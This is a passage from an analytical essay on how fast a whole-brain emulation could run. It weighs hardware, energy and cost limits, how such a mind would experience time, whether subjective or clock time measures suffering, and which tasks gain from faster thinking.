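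Programmers could also use longer time steps. Going from 0.1 to 1 millisecond made the fly simulation up to four times faster, and its average firing rates stayed close to the original's. But Wang and colleagues had to round the fly's synaptic delay from 1.8 to 2 milliseconds. Average rates are also a weak test if the timing of individual spikes matters.

Perhaps the most useful change would be to exchange spikes less often between distant parts of the brain. The 5× estimate assumes that all 20,000 GPUs wait for each other at every step, but a spike takes several milliseconds to travel between most pairs of distant brain areas. If the shortest delay between two groups of chips were 2 milliseconds, the groups could run 20 steps before exchanging spikes. At 100×, they would have 20 microseconds between exchanges instead of 1. Wang and colleagues similarly wrote one of their reference programs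 to update the fly's neurons every 0.1 milliseconds but exchange spikes only once per millisecond.

This method would not help within a brain area, where delays can be shorter than a millisecond and chips must still exchange spikes at nearly every step. But each area would need only a small part of the machine, so its chips could be close together. The whole emulation could then run about as fast as its slowest area, provided the long-distance messages arrived on time. If this worked, the roughly 20× that small machines reach today would be a better guide to the speed of a human emulation than the 1/120× of the largest simulation. So far, the fly program has used the method on only eight processes.

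## What speed costs in energy, hardware and money

A machine that could run a brain at 1,000× would still need a power supply, and somebody would have to pay for it.

A subjective hour of thought takes about the same computing at any speed. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, that hour is 36 million steps. The computer must update the same neurons and deliver the same spikes whether it runs those steps in an hour or in 3.6 seconds. The energy needed for a subjective hour therefore stays about the same, while power (energy per second of clock time) rises in proportion to the speed-up.

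### From megawatts to terawatts

The power that an emulation needs is roughly

*P* = *N* × *r* × *e* × *S*,

where *N* is the number of synapses, *r* is the number of events per synapse per second of brain time, *e* is the energy per synaptic event and *S* is the speed-up factor. Schöfmann and colleagues provide a recent figure for *e*. Their four Graphcore chips used about 11,400 joules to simulate 15 minutes of cortical activity, which comes to 13 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per event.

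If each of the brain's 170 trillion or so synapses handles one event per second, a real-time emulation needs

170 × 10¹² × 13 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 2.2 million watts.

A living brain runs on about 20 watts, so the chips use roughly 110,000 times as much energy for the same number of events.

| Speed-up factor | Power at 13 nanojoules per event | Power at the brain's own efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.2 megawatts | 20 watts |
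| 1,000× | 2.2 gigawatts | 20 kilowatts |
| 10,000× | 22 gigawatts | 200 kilowatts |
| 1,000,000× | 2.2 terawatts | 20 megawatts |

Two large nuclear reactors could power one emulation at 1,000×. At 1,000,000×, one emulation would use nearly two-thirds of the world's electricity generation, which averages about 3.5 terawatts.

The real figures would probably be higher. The simulated neurons were very simple, and their synapses couldn't learn. Schöfmann and colleagues counted only the power used by the chips, not by the host computer or the cooling. Their network also fired at 3.2 Hz, about three times as often as this example assumes. Chips use energy to update neurons and wait for messages even when few spikes arrive, so a quieter network would probably use more energy per event. If a lower firing rate saved no energy, a real-time emulation would need about 7 megawatts.

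Better chips would reduce these numbers. Among the results Schöfmann and colleagues compare, the energy per event fell from 601 nanojoules on SpiNNaker in 2019 to 13 nanojoules in their own, a 46-fold improvement in seven years. Some groups measured whole circuit boards and others only the chips, so the true improvement may be smaller. Approaching the brain's efficiency would take three more improvements of that size.

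At the highest speeds, removing heat is a harder problem than supplying electricity. Signal delays would limit a machine running at 1,000,000× to about 3 metres across, even on the generous assumption about the brain's own delays. A sphere that wide has a surface area of 28 square metres, so to shed 2.2 terawatts it would have to give off more than a thousand times as much heat per square metre as the surface of the Sun. At the brain's efficiency, it would produce only 20 megawatts, which about 100 litres of water per second could carry away by warming 50 degrees. Engineers would therefore have to close most of the efficiency gap before running an emulation a million times faster than a person, whatever their budget.

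At 1,000× the problem is much easier. The machine could be up to 3 kilometres wide, and a large nuclear reactor already gets rid of about 2 gigawatts of waste heat.

### When faster parts become less efficient

Power stays proportional to speed only while each operation takes the same amount of energy. Adding processors keeps the energy per operation roughly constant, until the processors spend too much of their time coordinating. Running each processor faster raises it, because transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy per switch rises with the square of the voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, doubling the clock rate quadruples the energy per subjective hour and multiplies the power by eight. Very slow processors also waste energy, because transistors leak current even when idle.

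Physics also sets a minimum. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases a bit of information, which includes overwriting an old value with a new one. The least heat it can release per bit, known as Landauer's limit, is

*kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 13 nanojoules would be enough to erase more than four trillion bits.

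Updating 86 billion five-compartment neurons takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second of brain time. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the limit implies a minimum power of 0.9 watts in real time and 0.9 megawatts at 1,000,000×. Delivering the spikes adds little to these figures. In principle, then, an emulation could run a million times faster than a person on less power than the Graphcore chips would need to run one in real time.

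Yudkowsky based his million-fold speed-up on the same limit. By the figures above, a brain uses about 0.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic event, which is 40 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. His figure is about right if each event erases around 40 bits. But the limit covers only the heat released by erasing bits. It leaves out the energy needed to move data along wires, which is a large part of what existing chips use, and it does not show that anyone can build such hardware.

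A computer could go below Landauer's limit by never erasing information. Reversible hardware would keep enough information to run every operation backwards, and its circuits would waste less energy per operation the more slowly they ran. Hanson expects emulations to use such hardware and to need much less energy than a brain does at the same speed.

He also expects them to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware. The equal split follows from a simple trade-off. If each circuit runs at speed *v*, the hardware cost per operation is proportional to 1/*v*, because a faster circuit does more before it wears out or becomes obsolete. The energy cost per operation is proportional to *v*. The total,

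*a*/*v* + *b* × *v*,

is lowest where the two terms are equal. A fast emulation would therefore use a great many circuits, each running fairly slowly. Nobody has built reversible hardware on anything like this scale, so Hanson's energy costs depend on a technology that may never be practical.

### Hanson's "top cheap" speed

Hanson argues that thinking twice as fast should cost about twice as much over a very wide range of speeds, because brains work in parallel. A slow emulation can use each processor to simulate many neurons. To speed it up, its owner can buy more processors and assign fewer neurons to each, so the cost per subjective hour stays the same. Eventually the work can't be divided any further, and any further speedup requires more expensive parts. In *Scales*, Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed.

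He puts it at a million times human speed or more. Real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a parallel program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of these switching cycles, it would finish in 15 nanoseconds, and

20 milliseconds / 15 nanoseconds ≈ 1.3 million.

Hanson thinks this is feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles. He adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling costs make the fastest circuits uneconomical.

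On an ordinary 2 GHz clock, the same 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, and the speed-up drops to 4,000×. If the emulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it needs 200 steps to cover 20 simulated milliseconds, which leaves only 50 cycles for each step.

In existing simulations, the hardware needed stops being proportional to speed much sooner. Schöfmann and colleagues' simulation ran slower on eight chips than on four, so the eight chips used nearly three times as much chip time for each second of simulated activity. For that network on those chips, the highest speed that doesn't require disproportionately more hardware is probably not far from 20×.

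### Why Hanson expects 1,000×

In *Variations*, another chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the first emulations to run at about human speed. He expects most later ones to settle within a factor of four of 1,000×, or between 250× and 4,000×, rather than at the top cheap speed.

He gave his main reason in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show. He expects an economy of emulations to double in size roughly every month. At 1,000×, an emulation experiences 83 years in a month, which is about as long as he thinks a mind can work before it becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones. Slower workers would have to retrain because their jobs would change before their careers ended.

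Signal delays discourage much higher speeds. Hanson assumes emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals arrive within their reaction time. A human reaction time of a tenth of a second shrinks to a tenth of a millisecond at 1,000×, just long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Workers at that speed could meet anyone in a large city without noticing a delay, while workers at 10,000× could do so only within 1.5 kilometres. Hanson therefore thinks typical speeds might slowly fall as cities grow.

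The 1,000× figure is only as reliable as Hanson's estimate that the economy would double every month, which he derives from how quickly factories can produce their own mass in goods and from how much growth accelerated in earlier eras. The present economy doubles about every 15 years, and at that rate a speed of only about 7× would fit a century-long career into one doubling. His argument concerns which speed would be convenient in a particular economy, and provides no independent evidence that hardware could run an emulation at 1,000×.

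In *Em City By Combo Auction*, Hanson instead expected minds in city centres to speed up until doubling their speed would much more than double the cost of computing. That would put them at the top cheap speed, a thousand times his usual estimate. In *Henson On Ems*, he was more doubtful about high speeds, because running a million times faster should cost a million times as much and emulations might not be able to afford it.

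The second view fits the rest of his forecast better. He expects wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an emulation's hardware, energy and other support. A worker on such wages could pay for extra speed only if finishing the work sooner earned more.

### Fast managers and slow retirees

Extra speed would be worth more in some jobs than in others. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson expects managers and software engineers to run faster than other workers. A fast manager can supervise more people and hold more of a project in one mind, which reduces meetings and misunderstandings. A firm could also speed up whichever team had fallen behind, so large projects would finish on time more often.

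He expects speeds to cluster, because people who work together need to run at the same pace to talk easily. Each common speed would be about eight times the next one down. People would usually run faster at leisure than at work, so that a worker could rest for an evening while colleagues barely noticed the absence.

Retired emulations would run slowly. One that had become too inflexible to work could drop from 1,000× to 1× and cut its running costs by 99.9%, or go much slower still. The cost of memory is the only limit on these savings, as *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains. An emulation running twice as fast as another needs twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory. Halving an emulation's speed therefore nearly halves its cost as long as computing is the main expense. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves almost nothing.

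In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson uses estimates from AI Impacts to work out where that happens. He puts the lowest sensible speed between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth, at which a retiree would experience about a third of a second per century. Hanson adds that the ratio between the two costs has changed little in four decades, which gives him some hope that it will hold in future.

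### Why anyone would run slowly

If cost is proportional to speed up to 1,000,000×, a subjective hour costs the same at any speed in that range, and it isn't obvious why any worker would choose a slower one. Readers raised this objection with Hanson. In one of his examples, a firm has 256 workers and 64 line managers running at 1×, with a chief executive at 21×. One reader asked why the firm would not use 16 workers, four line managers and a chief executive, all at 16×. This team could do the same work in the same time with slightly less computing power, and it would need memory for 21 minds instead of 321.

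Hanson replied that fast emulations have to be close together to talk naturally, so they take up more expensive space. Each task involves particular people, who may be far away. He also thinks most tasks have a deadline, and finishing much earlier brings little reward.

This explains why few emulations would run at the highest speeds, but it doesn't really explain the workers at 1×. By his estimate, emulations could run at 1,000× and still talk to anyone in the same city, so a firm could replace its slow workers with a few fast ones without moving them closer together. Other readers suggested that the firm might need 256 different skills, for example to translate a book into 256 languages. That is a better reason, although the firm could run each translator quickly for a short time and then pause it.

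Savings on memory matter less than the objection implies, at least on Hanson's numbers. If memory costs as much as computing only at a ten-billionth of human speed, it is a negligible part of the total cost at human speed.

### What an hour would cost now

On existing hardware, memory accounts for most of the cost. In the rough 2026 estimate that gave a top speed of about 5×, holding the synapses takes 10,000 to 40,000 H100 GPUs. At about $2 per hour each, renting them would cost $20,000 to $80,000 per hour, with a central figure of $40,000.

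The emulation needs all 20,000 GPUs at any speed, so running it faster, up to the limit of this hardware, lowers the cost per subjective hour. At the central price, a subjective hour costs $40,000 in real time and $8,000 at 5×. The estimate puts a senior knowledge worker at about $200 per hour, so the emulation is 40 to 200 times as expensive. The same GPUs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, so to justify its cost the emulation would have to do something those copies could not.

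Running a mind slowly on GPUs would be extremely wasteful, since each subjective hour would cost $400,000 at a tenth of human speed. A retiree would have to move to cheaper storage, such as ordinary cloud storage at about $20 per terabyte per month. A month of storage there would cost roughly as much as an hour of running on GPUs. At those prices, memory and computing would cost the same at somewhere between a hundredth and a thousandth of human speed, which is far faster than the speeds in Hanson's range.

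Renting ten times as many GPUs would cost $400,000 per hour. Even if they reached 6× to 11× human speed, each subjective hour would cost about $36,000 to $67,000. The top cheap speed for a detailed emulation on GPUs is therefore about 5× at best, and Hanson's figure is at least 200,000 times higher.

Future hardware might keep costs proportional to speed for longer. But if a subjective hour still cost $8,000, an emulation would cost $8 million per clock hour at 1,000× and $8 billion at 1,000,000×. The world economy produces about $13 billion of goods and services per hour. At 1,000×, one emulation would need the equivalent of 4 million H100s, about a tenth of all the AI computing power that will exist by the end of this year, according to the 2026 estimate.

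Electricity is a small part of these costs. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them use up to 14 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs up to $1,400 per hour, less than 4% of the rent. At 5× speed, the chips use up to 2.8 megawatt-hours per subjective hour. This is close to the 2.2 that the Graphcore figure implies, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the neuron models are so different. More energy-efficient chips would make emulation much cheaper only if they also cost less to buy or had more memory.

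The level of biological detail could change the price more than anything else. Erdil cited an estimate that one H100 does about as much arithmetic as a brain. If a single GPU could run a mind, a subjective hour would cost $2, and a machine that kept cost proportional to speed could run that mind at 1,000× for $2,000 per real hour. But an H100 has less than a hundredth of a bit of memory for each synapse in the brain. A program that fit in that memory could not store a particular person's synapses individually, so it would have to reproduce the person's thinking in a far more compact form.

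## Time as a fast emulation would experience it

A subjective hour should feel like an ordinary hour to an emulation, however fast it runs. People sense time by comparing one process with another, such as a thought with a heartbeat, or a note with the memory of the note before. If the computer speeds up every process by the same factor, these comparisons stay the same, so the emulation could discover its own speed only by looking at something outside the program.

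Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) describes an emulation that runs at 1,000× and watches the physical world through a camera. In the time a dropped coffee mug takes to fall, the emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails. It would get through 1,000 times as much brain activity as a human in the same period, which the paper distinguishes from a distorted sense of time. A person who thinks it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two has misjudged the time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a stimulant that makes thoughts race probably makes the brain jump between thoughts more often without speeding up its basic computations.

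A fast emulation would need special equipment to see the world in smooth slow motion. An ordinary camera takes 60 pictures a second, so an emulation running at 1,000× human speed would see a new picture every 17 subjective seconds. A camera fast enough to make motion look smooth would have a thousandth of the usual time to gather light for each picture. Speech would be inaudible without processing, because a voice that vibrates 200 times a second would vibrate once every five subjective seconds.

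### The falling teacup

In Bostrom's version of the example, which Milan transcribes, a friend drops a teacup in front of a mind running at 10,000×. The mind watches the cup fall "over the course of several hours" and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

"Several hours" is too long. A cup that falls 0.75 metres, about the height of a table, takes

√(2 × 0.75 / 9.81) ≈ 0.39 seconds,

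which is 65 subjective minutes at 10,000×. For the fall to last three hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly 6 metres, or the mind would have to run at about 28,000×. The rest of the picture is about right. The cup would descend at the pace of the tip of a clock's minute hand, and the friend, who needs about a fifth of a second to react, would not begin to move for half an hour.

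### Evidence from accidents and animals

Nobody has run a human mind at a different speed, so descriptions of how a fast emulation would experience time follow from the definition of an emulation, not from observation. The nearest evidence comes from people in danger and animals with fast senses. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) discusses both.

People in accidents often report that time slowed down. Mogensen quotes a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour and who felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. One explanation is that thoughts speed up in an emergency, which makes outside events seem slow. However, an experiment on people in a frightening free fall found no sign that they could see faster changes than usual, so the effect does not seem to come from a general speed-up of the brain.

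Animals provide better evidence that perception can run at different rates. A flickering light looks steady to people at about 60 flashes a second. The pied flycatcher, a small bird, can still see the flicker at rates approaching 146, and the limit for honeybees, dragonflies and flies is between 200 and 350. An assassin fly takes 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare to act on it, while the light-sensing cells in a human eye take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start signalling.

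Animals differ in how finely their vision divides time, but these differences are small compared with the speed-ups Bostrom describes. The insects with the fastest vision divide time about six times as finely as people do. This is not evidence that a bee thinks six times as fast as a person, let alone that a human mind would work normally at 1,000× speed.

### Conversation and distance

Signals outside the emulation would not speed up with it, so the world would seem much larger.

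| Speed-up factor | Distance light covers in a tenth of a subjective second | One-way signal to the far side of the Earth | A person's three-second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3,000 kilometres | 0.7 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 1,000× | 30 kilometres | 67 seconds | 50 minutes |
| 10,000× | 3 kilometres | 11 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| 1,000,000× | 30 metres | 18.5 hours | 35 days |

The signals in the table travel at the full speed of light. In optical fibre they would take 50% longer, so a message to the far side of the Earth would take more than a subjective day at 1,000,000×. A natural conversation needs the reply to come back in time, which halves the distances. That gives Hanson's 15 kilometres at 1,000× and 15 metres at 1,000,000×, so an emulation at the higher speed could chat only with others in the same building.

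Talking to ordinary people would be worse, since no network can shorten the time a person takes to speak. A fast emulation could treat people as correspondents, sending a question and doing something else for what it would experience as a few weeks. It could also slow down, but if it dropped from 1,000× to 1× for a ten-minute call, its colleagues still running at 1,000× would experience about a week in that time.

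Travel would seem slower still. At 1,000×, an hour's journey across a city would feel like 42 days, and a seven-month flight to Mars would feel like more than 580 years. Hanson expects this to encourage very local manufacturing and discourage space travel. An emulation could send its data instead of a body, but a detailed human emulation might need a million gigabytes or more, which would take over two hours to send at a trillion bits a second. If its operator paused it during the transfer, the emulation would not experience the delay, but colleagues running at 1,000× would experience about three months before it arrived.

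All of this gives fast minds a strong reason to live close together, among others of about the same speed.

### Virtual rooms and tiny bodies

Fast minds would also have good reason to prefer virtual surroundings to physical ones. To an emulation running at 1,000×, a physical door that takes two seconds to open would seem to take 33 minutes, while a virtual door could open at any speed the program sets. Hanson expects most emulations to work in virtual offices and spend their leisure in comfortable, beautiful virtual worlds. He thinks intelligent simulated characters, unlike scenery, would usually be too expensive, so an emulation that wanted company would usually need another emulation.

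Some work would still require a physical body, and Hanson argues that a faster mind would find a proportionally smaller body natural to control. At 1,000×, the body would be a millimetre or two tall. Limbs of similar construction move at roughly the same speed in metres per second whatever their size, so an arm a thousandth as long completes a swing in about a thousandth of the time. If the same mind controlled a human-sized robot, a half-second reach would last more than eight subjective minutes.

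An object dropped from a person's waist height lands in about 0.4 seconds. For the tiny body, a fall from its own waist height would take 13 subjective seconds, even without air resistance, so gravity would seem weak. Wind would seem strong, because a small body has far more surface area for its weight.

The argument uses ordinary mechanics and is fairly convincing at 1,000×, if engineers can build such machines. The computer would have to sit outside the body, within about 15 kilometres, and control it by radio. At 1,000,000× the body would be less than 2 micrometres tall, smaller than a red blood cell, and a miniature person with working arms and legs no longer makes much sense.

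### What a human mind might not bear

Bostrom counts stamina among the advantages of digital minds. In the excerpt that AI Impacts reproduces, he notes that brains tire after a few hours of work and begin to decay permanently after a few decades of subjective time, while microprocessors do neither. But this compares only the hardware, and an emulation that copied the causes of tiredness would still get tired. Programmers could presumably leave out the death of neurons, but removing the need for sleep could be much harder, because they would first have to know what sleep does for the brain and supply it in some other way.

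The rest of the body would also have to keep pace with the neurons. A brain relies on breathing, a heartbeat, meals, changing hormone levels and a cycle of day and night. If the program ran the neurons at 1,000× but took its heartbeat from a device that beat once a second, the emulation would feel its heart beat every 17 minutes. Its virtual sun would have to rise every 86 seconds of outside time, and eight hours of sleep would last 29 seconds. None of this seems especially difficult, but the program has to include every rhythm that the brain depends on.

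Experience may age a mind even if its neurons never decay. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, because complex systems adapted to one environment tend to lose the ability to adapt to another. Three subjective centuries would take less than four months of calendar time at 1,000× and under three hours at 1,000,000×.

This is an argument by analogy, with little direct evidence behind it. Old people do often become set in their ways, but it is hard to tell whether aging brain tissue or long-held habits are responsible. Nobody has lived much beyond 120 years, so no one has observed a human mind in its third century. An employer could avoid the problem by going back to an earlier saved copy, and Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save one every five subjective minutes. That would restore a flexible worker, but the copy would lack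 the old mind's later memories, and the old mind itself would not be helped.

Memory might be less of a constraint. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, and says it is unclear whether people ever use up their capacity. If each of the brain's 180 trillion or more synapses could hold one bit, the brain would have room for at least 180,000 lifetimes of memories. This calculation is very crude, since memories probably share synapses and new ones can interfere with old ones.

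Isolation could be the worst danger. At 1,000,000×, an emulation that lost its network connection for an hour would spend 114 years alone. If it asked its human operators a question and they answered a day later, it would have waited more than 2,700 years. People can suffer badly from far shorter solitude, so it would be reckless to assume that a copy of a human mind could bear this. Operators could avoid the danger by running several minds together at the same speed, or by having the program pause whenever the connection fails, since a paused emulation would not experience the gap.

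Hanson expects most emulations to fear theft of their minds, partly because a thief could torture the copy. A thief who ran a stolen copy at 1,000× human speed for a weekend could put it through five and a half subjective years.

### Does subjective time determine how much a mind suffers?

Ethicists disagree about whether such a weekend contains five and a half years of suffering or only two days. The question arises only if an emulation can have conscious experiences, which the following arguments assume.

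Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether a fast emulation's prison sentence should be measured in calendar time or subjective time. For an emulation running at 1,000×, a four-year sentence would last 4,000 subjective years if measured by the calendar, but only 35 hours of calendar time if measured subjectively. A court could avoid the choice by slowing the prisoner to 1×, though some would regard that as an extra punishment. They also ask whether a doctor should treat a fast mind's pain before a human's, since each minute of delay means more subjective pain. Their proposed Principle of Subjective Rate of Time holds that when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts", though they say they are not arguing for it. Bostrom's *Desire, time and ethical weight* (2006) had already proposed measuring how long a desire lasts in subjective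 time.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list speed as one way to achieve this. A rich person can buy only a limited number of extra years of life, whereas a digital mind could buy faster hardware and fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year. If subjective time is the right measure, such minds could have very strong claims on resources that people also need.

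Speed adds less to this argument than it seems to. As long as cost is proportional to speed, one emulation at 1,000× gets no more subjective years out of a given budget than a thousand emulations at 1×. Speed does change who gets those years. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two claims, that one digital mind could outweigh a person and that a huge number of them could. Speed, at least, clearly supports the first, because all the extra years go to one individual.

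#### The case for subjective time

*Subjective Duration* (Lee 2013) gives a simple example in favour of subjective time, then argues against the usual explanation of it. Someone has to choose between two equally intense sessions of pain, each an hour long by the clock. Just before one of them, all the processing in the person's brain will speed up to twice its normal rate, so that session will be just like two ordinary sessions in a row. Lee thinks common sense favours choosing the session at normal speed.

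Mogensen describes another argument that many people find persuasive. In a thought experiment, tiny probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system from birth to death. A computer later simulates her whole life twice, once in less than an hour and once over several decades. Both runs contain exactly the same thoughts and feelings in the same order, and neither simulated woman could tell which run she was in. It seems to follow that her pains are equally bad in both, which can be true only if clock time doesn't matter.

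#### The case against it

Lee objects that nobody can find anything in the pain itself that makes it subjectively longer. He imagines two people, one with a faster brain, in equally intense pain for five minutes. At every moment, both feel the same thing. Lee believes that an experience over time is nothing more than the experiences at each moment, so he concludes that the two pains do not differ in themselves. The faster person may have more thoughts during the pain and remember it as longer, but those thoughts and memories aren't part of the pain.

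This reasoning also counts against clock time. Matching moments in the same way, Lee accepts that five minutes of constant pain is intrinsically no different from fifteen, and that there may be no straightforward way to measure amounts of pain. He admits that this is a lot to accept. Many people would sooner give up his assumption about moments than agree that a short pain and a long one are intrinsically the same.

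Mogensen rejects subjective time in favor of clock time. He considers theories of what it means for time to feel slow and asks whether what each one describes would make a pain worse. On one theory, time feels slow when thoughts run fast compared with outside events. Mogensen sees no reason why faster thoughts alone would make a pain worse. He is probably right, but the theory fits a car crash better than an emulation, where the pain speeds up along with the thoughts. In a virtual world that ran equally fast, the emulation would never notice a mismatch between its thoughts and outside events.

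On the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels slow when there are more frames per second. Mogensen thinks that might make a pain worse if people are briefly unconscious between frames, because extra frames would fill in the gaps. But this sets a limit. If each moment of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, filling every gap makes the pain worse by a factor of at most

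1 + *y*/*x*.

If conscious moments lasted 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them lasted 90, for example, a pain could be at most 10 times worse, however fast the mind ran. For a pain to be a thousand times worse, people in pain would normally have to be conscious of it for only a thousandth of the time. Mogensen adds that even this explanation is about clock time, since the pain is worse only because it fills more of that time.

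He replies to the replayed life by arguing that experiences can match at every moment without being equally bad. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and another that feels the same pain for two. Each moment of the shorter pain matches a moment of the longer one, so neither mind could tell which pain it had, yet the two-second pain is surely worse.

The example seems weaker than the argument it is meant to answer. At the same speed, two seconds of pain involve twice as much brain activity as one, whereas the fast and slow replays involve the same amount. Someone could therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse and still hold that the replays are equally bad. Mogensen also argues that a theory which treats the mind as a pure sequence of computations leaves out time, which a complete account of consciousness would have to include. That may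 be true, but it does not show that a pain gets worse when the same events are spread over more clock time. The case for subjective time also does not depend on computers. It is just as strong for two brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other.

#### Problems with clock time

Measuring experiences by clock time also has awkward consequences for digital minds. A reader of *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his paper, pointed out that a lower clock rate lengthens the wait between one set of signals and the next but doesn't slow the signals inside a chip. The reader thought this wait should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. In the fastest simulations of cortex, the cores already spend most of each step on coordination and waiting. If clock time were the right measure, an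 engineer who shortened the waits would make a simulated pain less bad without changing anything the mind felt or did.

Very slow minds are a harder case for measuring experience by clock time. For one of Hanson's retired emulations, running at a ten-billionth of human speed, a twinge that lasted a third of a subjective second would count as a hundred years of pain. Mogensen could answer that such a mind would be unconscious between steps, but that answer would also undermine clock time as a measure for faster emulations that spend most of their time waiting between steps.

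Subjective time therefore looks like the better measure for emulations, although its defenders still lack a good account of why it matters. Mogensen's doubts would make less practical difference here than for animals. He puts the probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10% to 30%, though he says this figure isn't very stable. Jason Schukraft, another researcher, puts it at 70%. If someone gave subjective time only a 10% chance of being the right measure, and clock time the other 90%, an hour of pain at 1,000× would count, on average, as about 100 hours at normal human speed. Averaging over moral theories in this way is controversial, but it shows that the stakes remain large even for a sceptic.

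Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that conscious computer systems are possible in principle, but most doubted that systems with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad had told them to assume that the first one would be a machine-learning system, so their answers are weak evidence about emulations. The sample probably also included too many people who already took digital minds seriously.

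## Which tasks gain most from faster thinking

A mind that runs at 1,000× finishes a task 1,000 times sooner only if the task consists entirely of thinking. Most tasks also involve waiting for something, such as a computer, a delivery or another person, and running the mind faster doesn't shorten those waits.

Amdahl's law, the formula for the gain from parallel processors, also works here. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time a person needs for a task, and a faster mind does the thinking *s* times as fast, the total gain is

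1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a task takes a person ten days, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for parts. A digital mind running at 1,000,000× would do the thinking in less than a second, but the parts would still take a day to arrive, so it would finish only ten times sooner. If half the time were spent waiting, it would finish only twice as soon.

| Share of the task that is thinking | Total gain at 10× | Total gain at 1,000× | Total gain at 1,000,000× |
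|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 500× | 999× |

A project gets at least half the benefit of a speed-up of *s* only if waiting takes up no more than about 1/*s* of the original time. For a project that takes a person a year, that allows just under nine hours of waiting at 1,000× and 32 seconds at 1,000,000×. Very few projects involve so little waiting, so whether hardware could ever reach 1,000,000× matters less than it seems.

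### What different tasks wait for

Mathematics, reading and planning come closest to pure thinking. Suppose a proof takes a mathematician 2,000 hours, including 10 hours of waiting for papers, computer checks and answers to questions. (The shares in this example and the next two are invented for illustration.) At 1,000× speed, the thinking takes about two hours but the waiting still takes 10, so the proof is finished 167× faster. If human referees then need 100 hours to check the proof in either case, the overall gain drops to 19×.

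Programming is almost pure thinking except when the programmer runs the program. Someone who stops every ten minutes for a 30-second test spends 95% of the time thinking, but can't work more than 21 times faster, however fast they think. At 1,000×, each test would last more than eight subjective hours, so the programmer would probably test less often and read the code more carefully first. Programmers in the 1960s did much the same when they had to wait hours for a shared computer to run their punched cards.

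Some work depends on long computer runs, which don't speed up with the mind. Suppose an engineer designs an aircraft wing in ten rounds, each with two days of thinking and one day of simulation. At 1,000×, the 20 days of thinking take half an hour, but the simulations still take ten days, so the gain is about 3× and would stay there at any higher speed.

More computers could shorten each simulation or test several designs at once, but an engineer emulated at 1,000× might already need millions of GPUs. AI researchers would face similar waits, because a three-month training run would last 250 subjective years at that speed. A company might well get more from using the chips for training than for speeding up a researcher.

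Tasks that depend on people, materials or living things gain least. If developing a drug takes one year of thinking and nine years of waiting for cell cultures, animals, patients and regulators, a mind running at 1,000× human speed would cut the total only from ten years to about nine. Engineers usually test concrete for strength after 28 days, which a builder thinking at that speed would experience as 77 years.

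Faster thinking can help a lot in a contest even when it hardly shortens the task. In a negotiation with people, for example, if the human side takes up half of the time, the talks can't go more than twice as fast. But a fast mind could think at length during every human reply and so prepare far better answers. A faster emulation would have the same advantage when negotiating with a slower one.

When a mind controls a machine, the machine's movements limit the benefit of thinking faster. A driver who reacted in a millisecond would avoid some accidents, but reacting in a microsecond would add almost nothing, since a car at motorway speed moves only about three centimetres in a millisecond.

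### What else limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a broader list of limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of AI systems that are each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He names five factors that would hold them back, much as a shortage of planes can limit an air force with plenty of pilots.

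1. The outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people and computers already can.
4. Laws, habits and institutions slow things down. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
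5. Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

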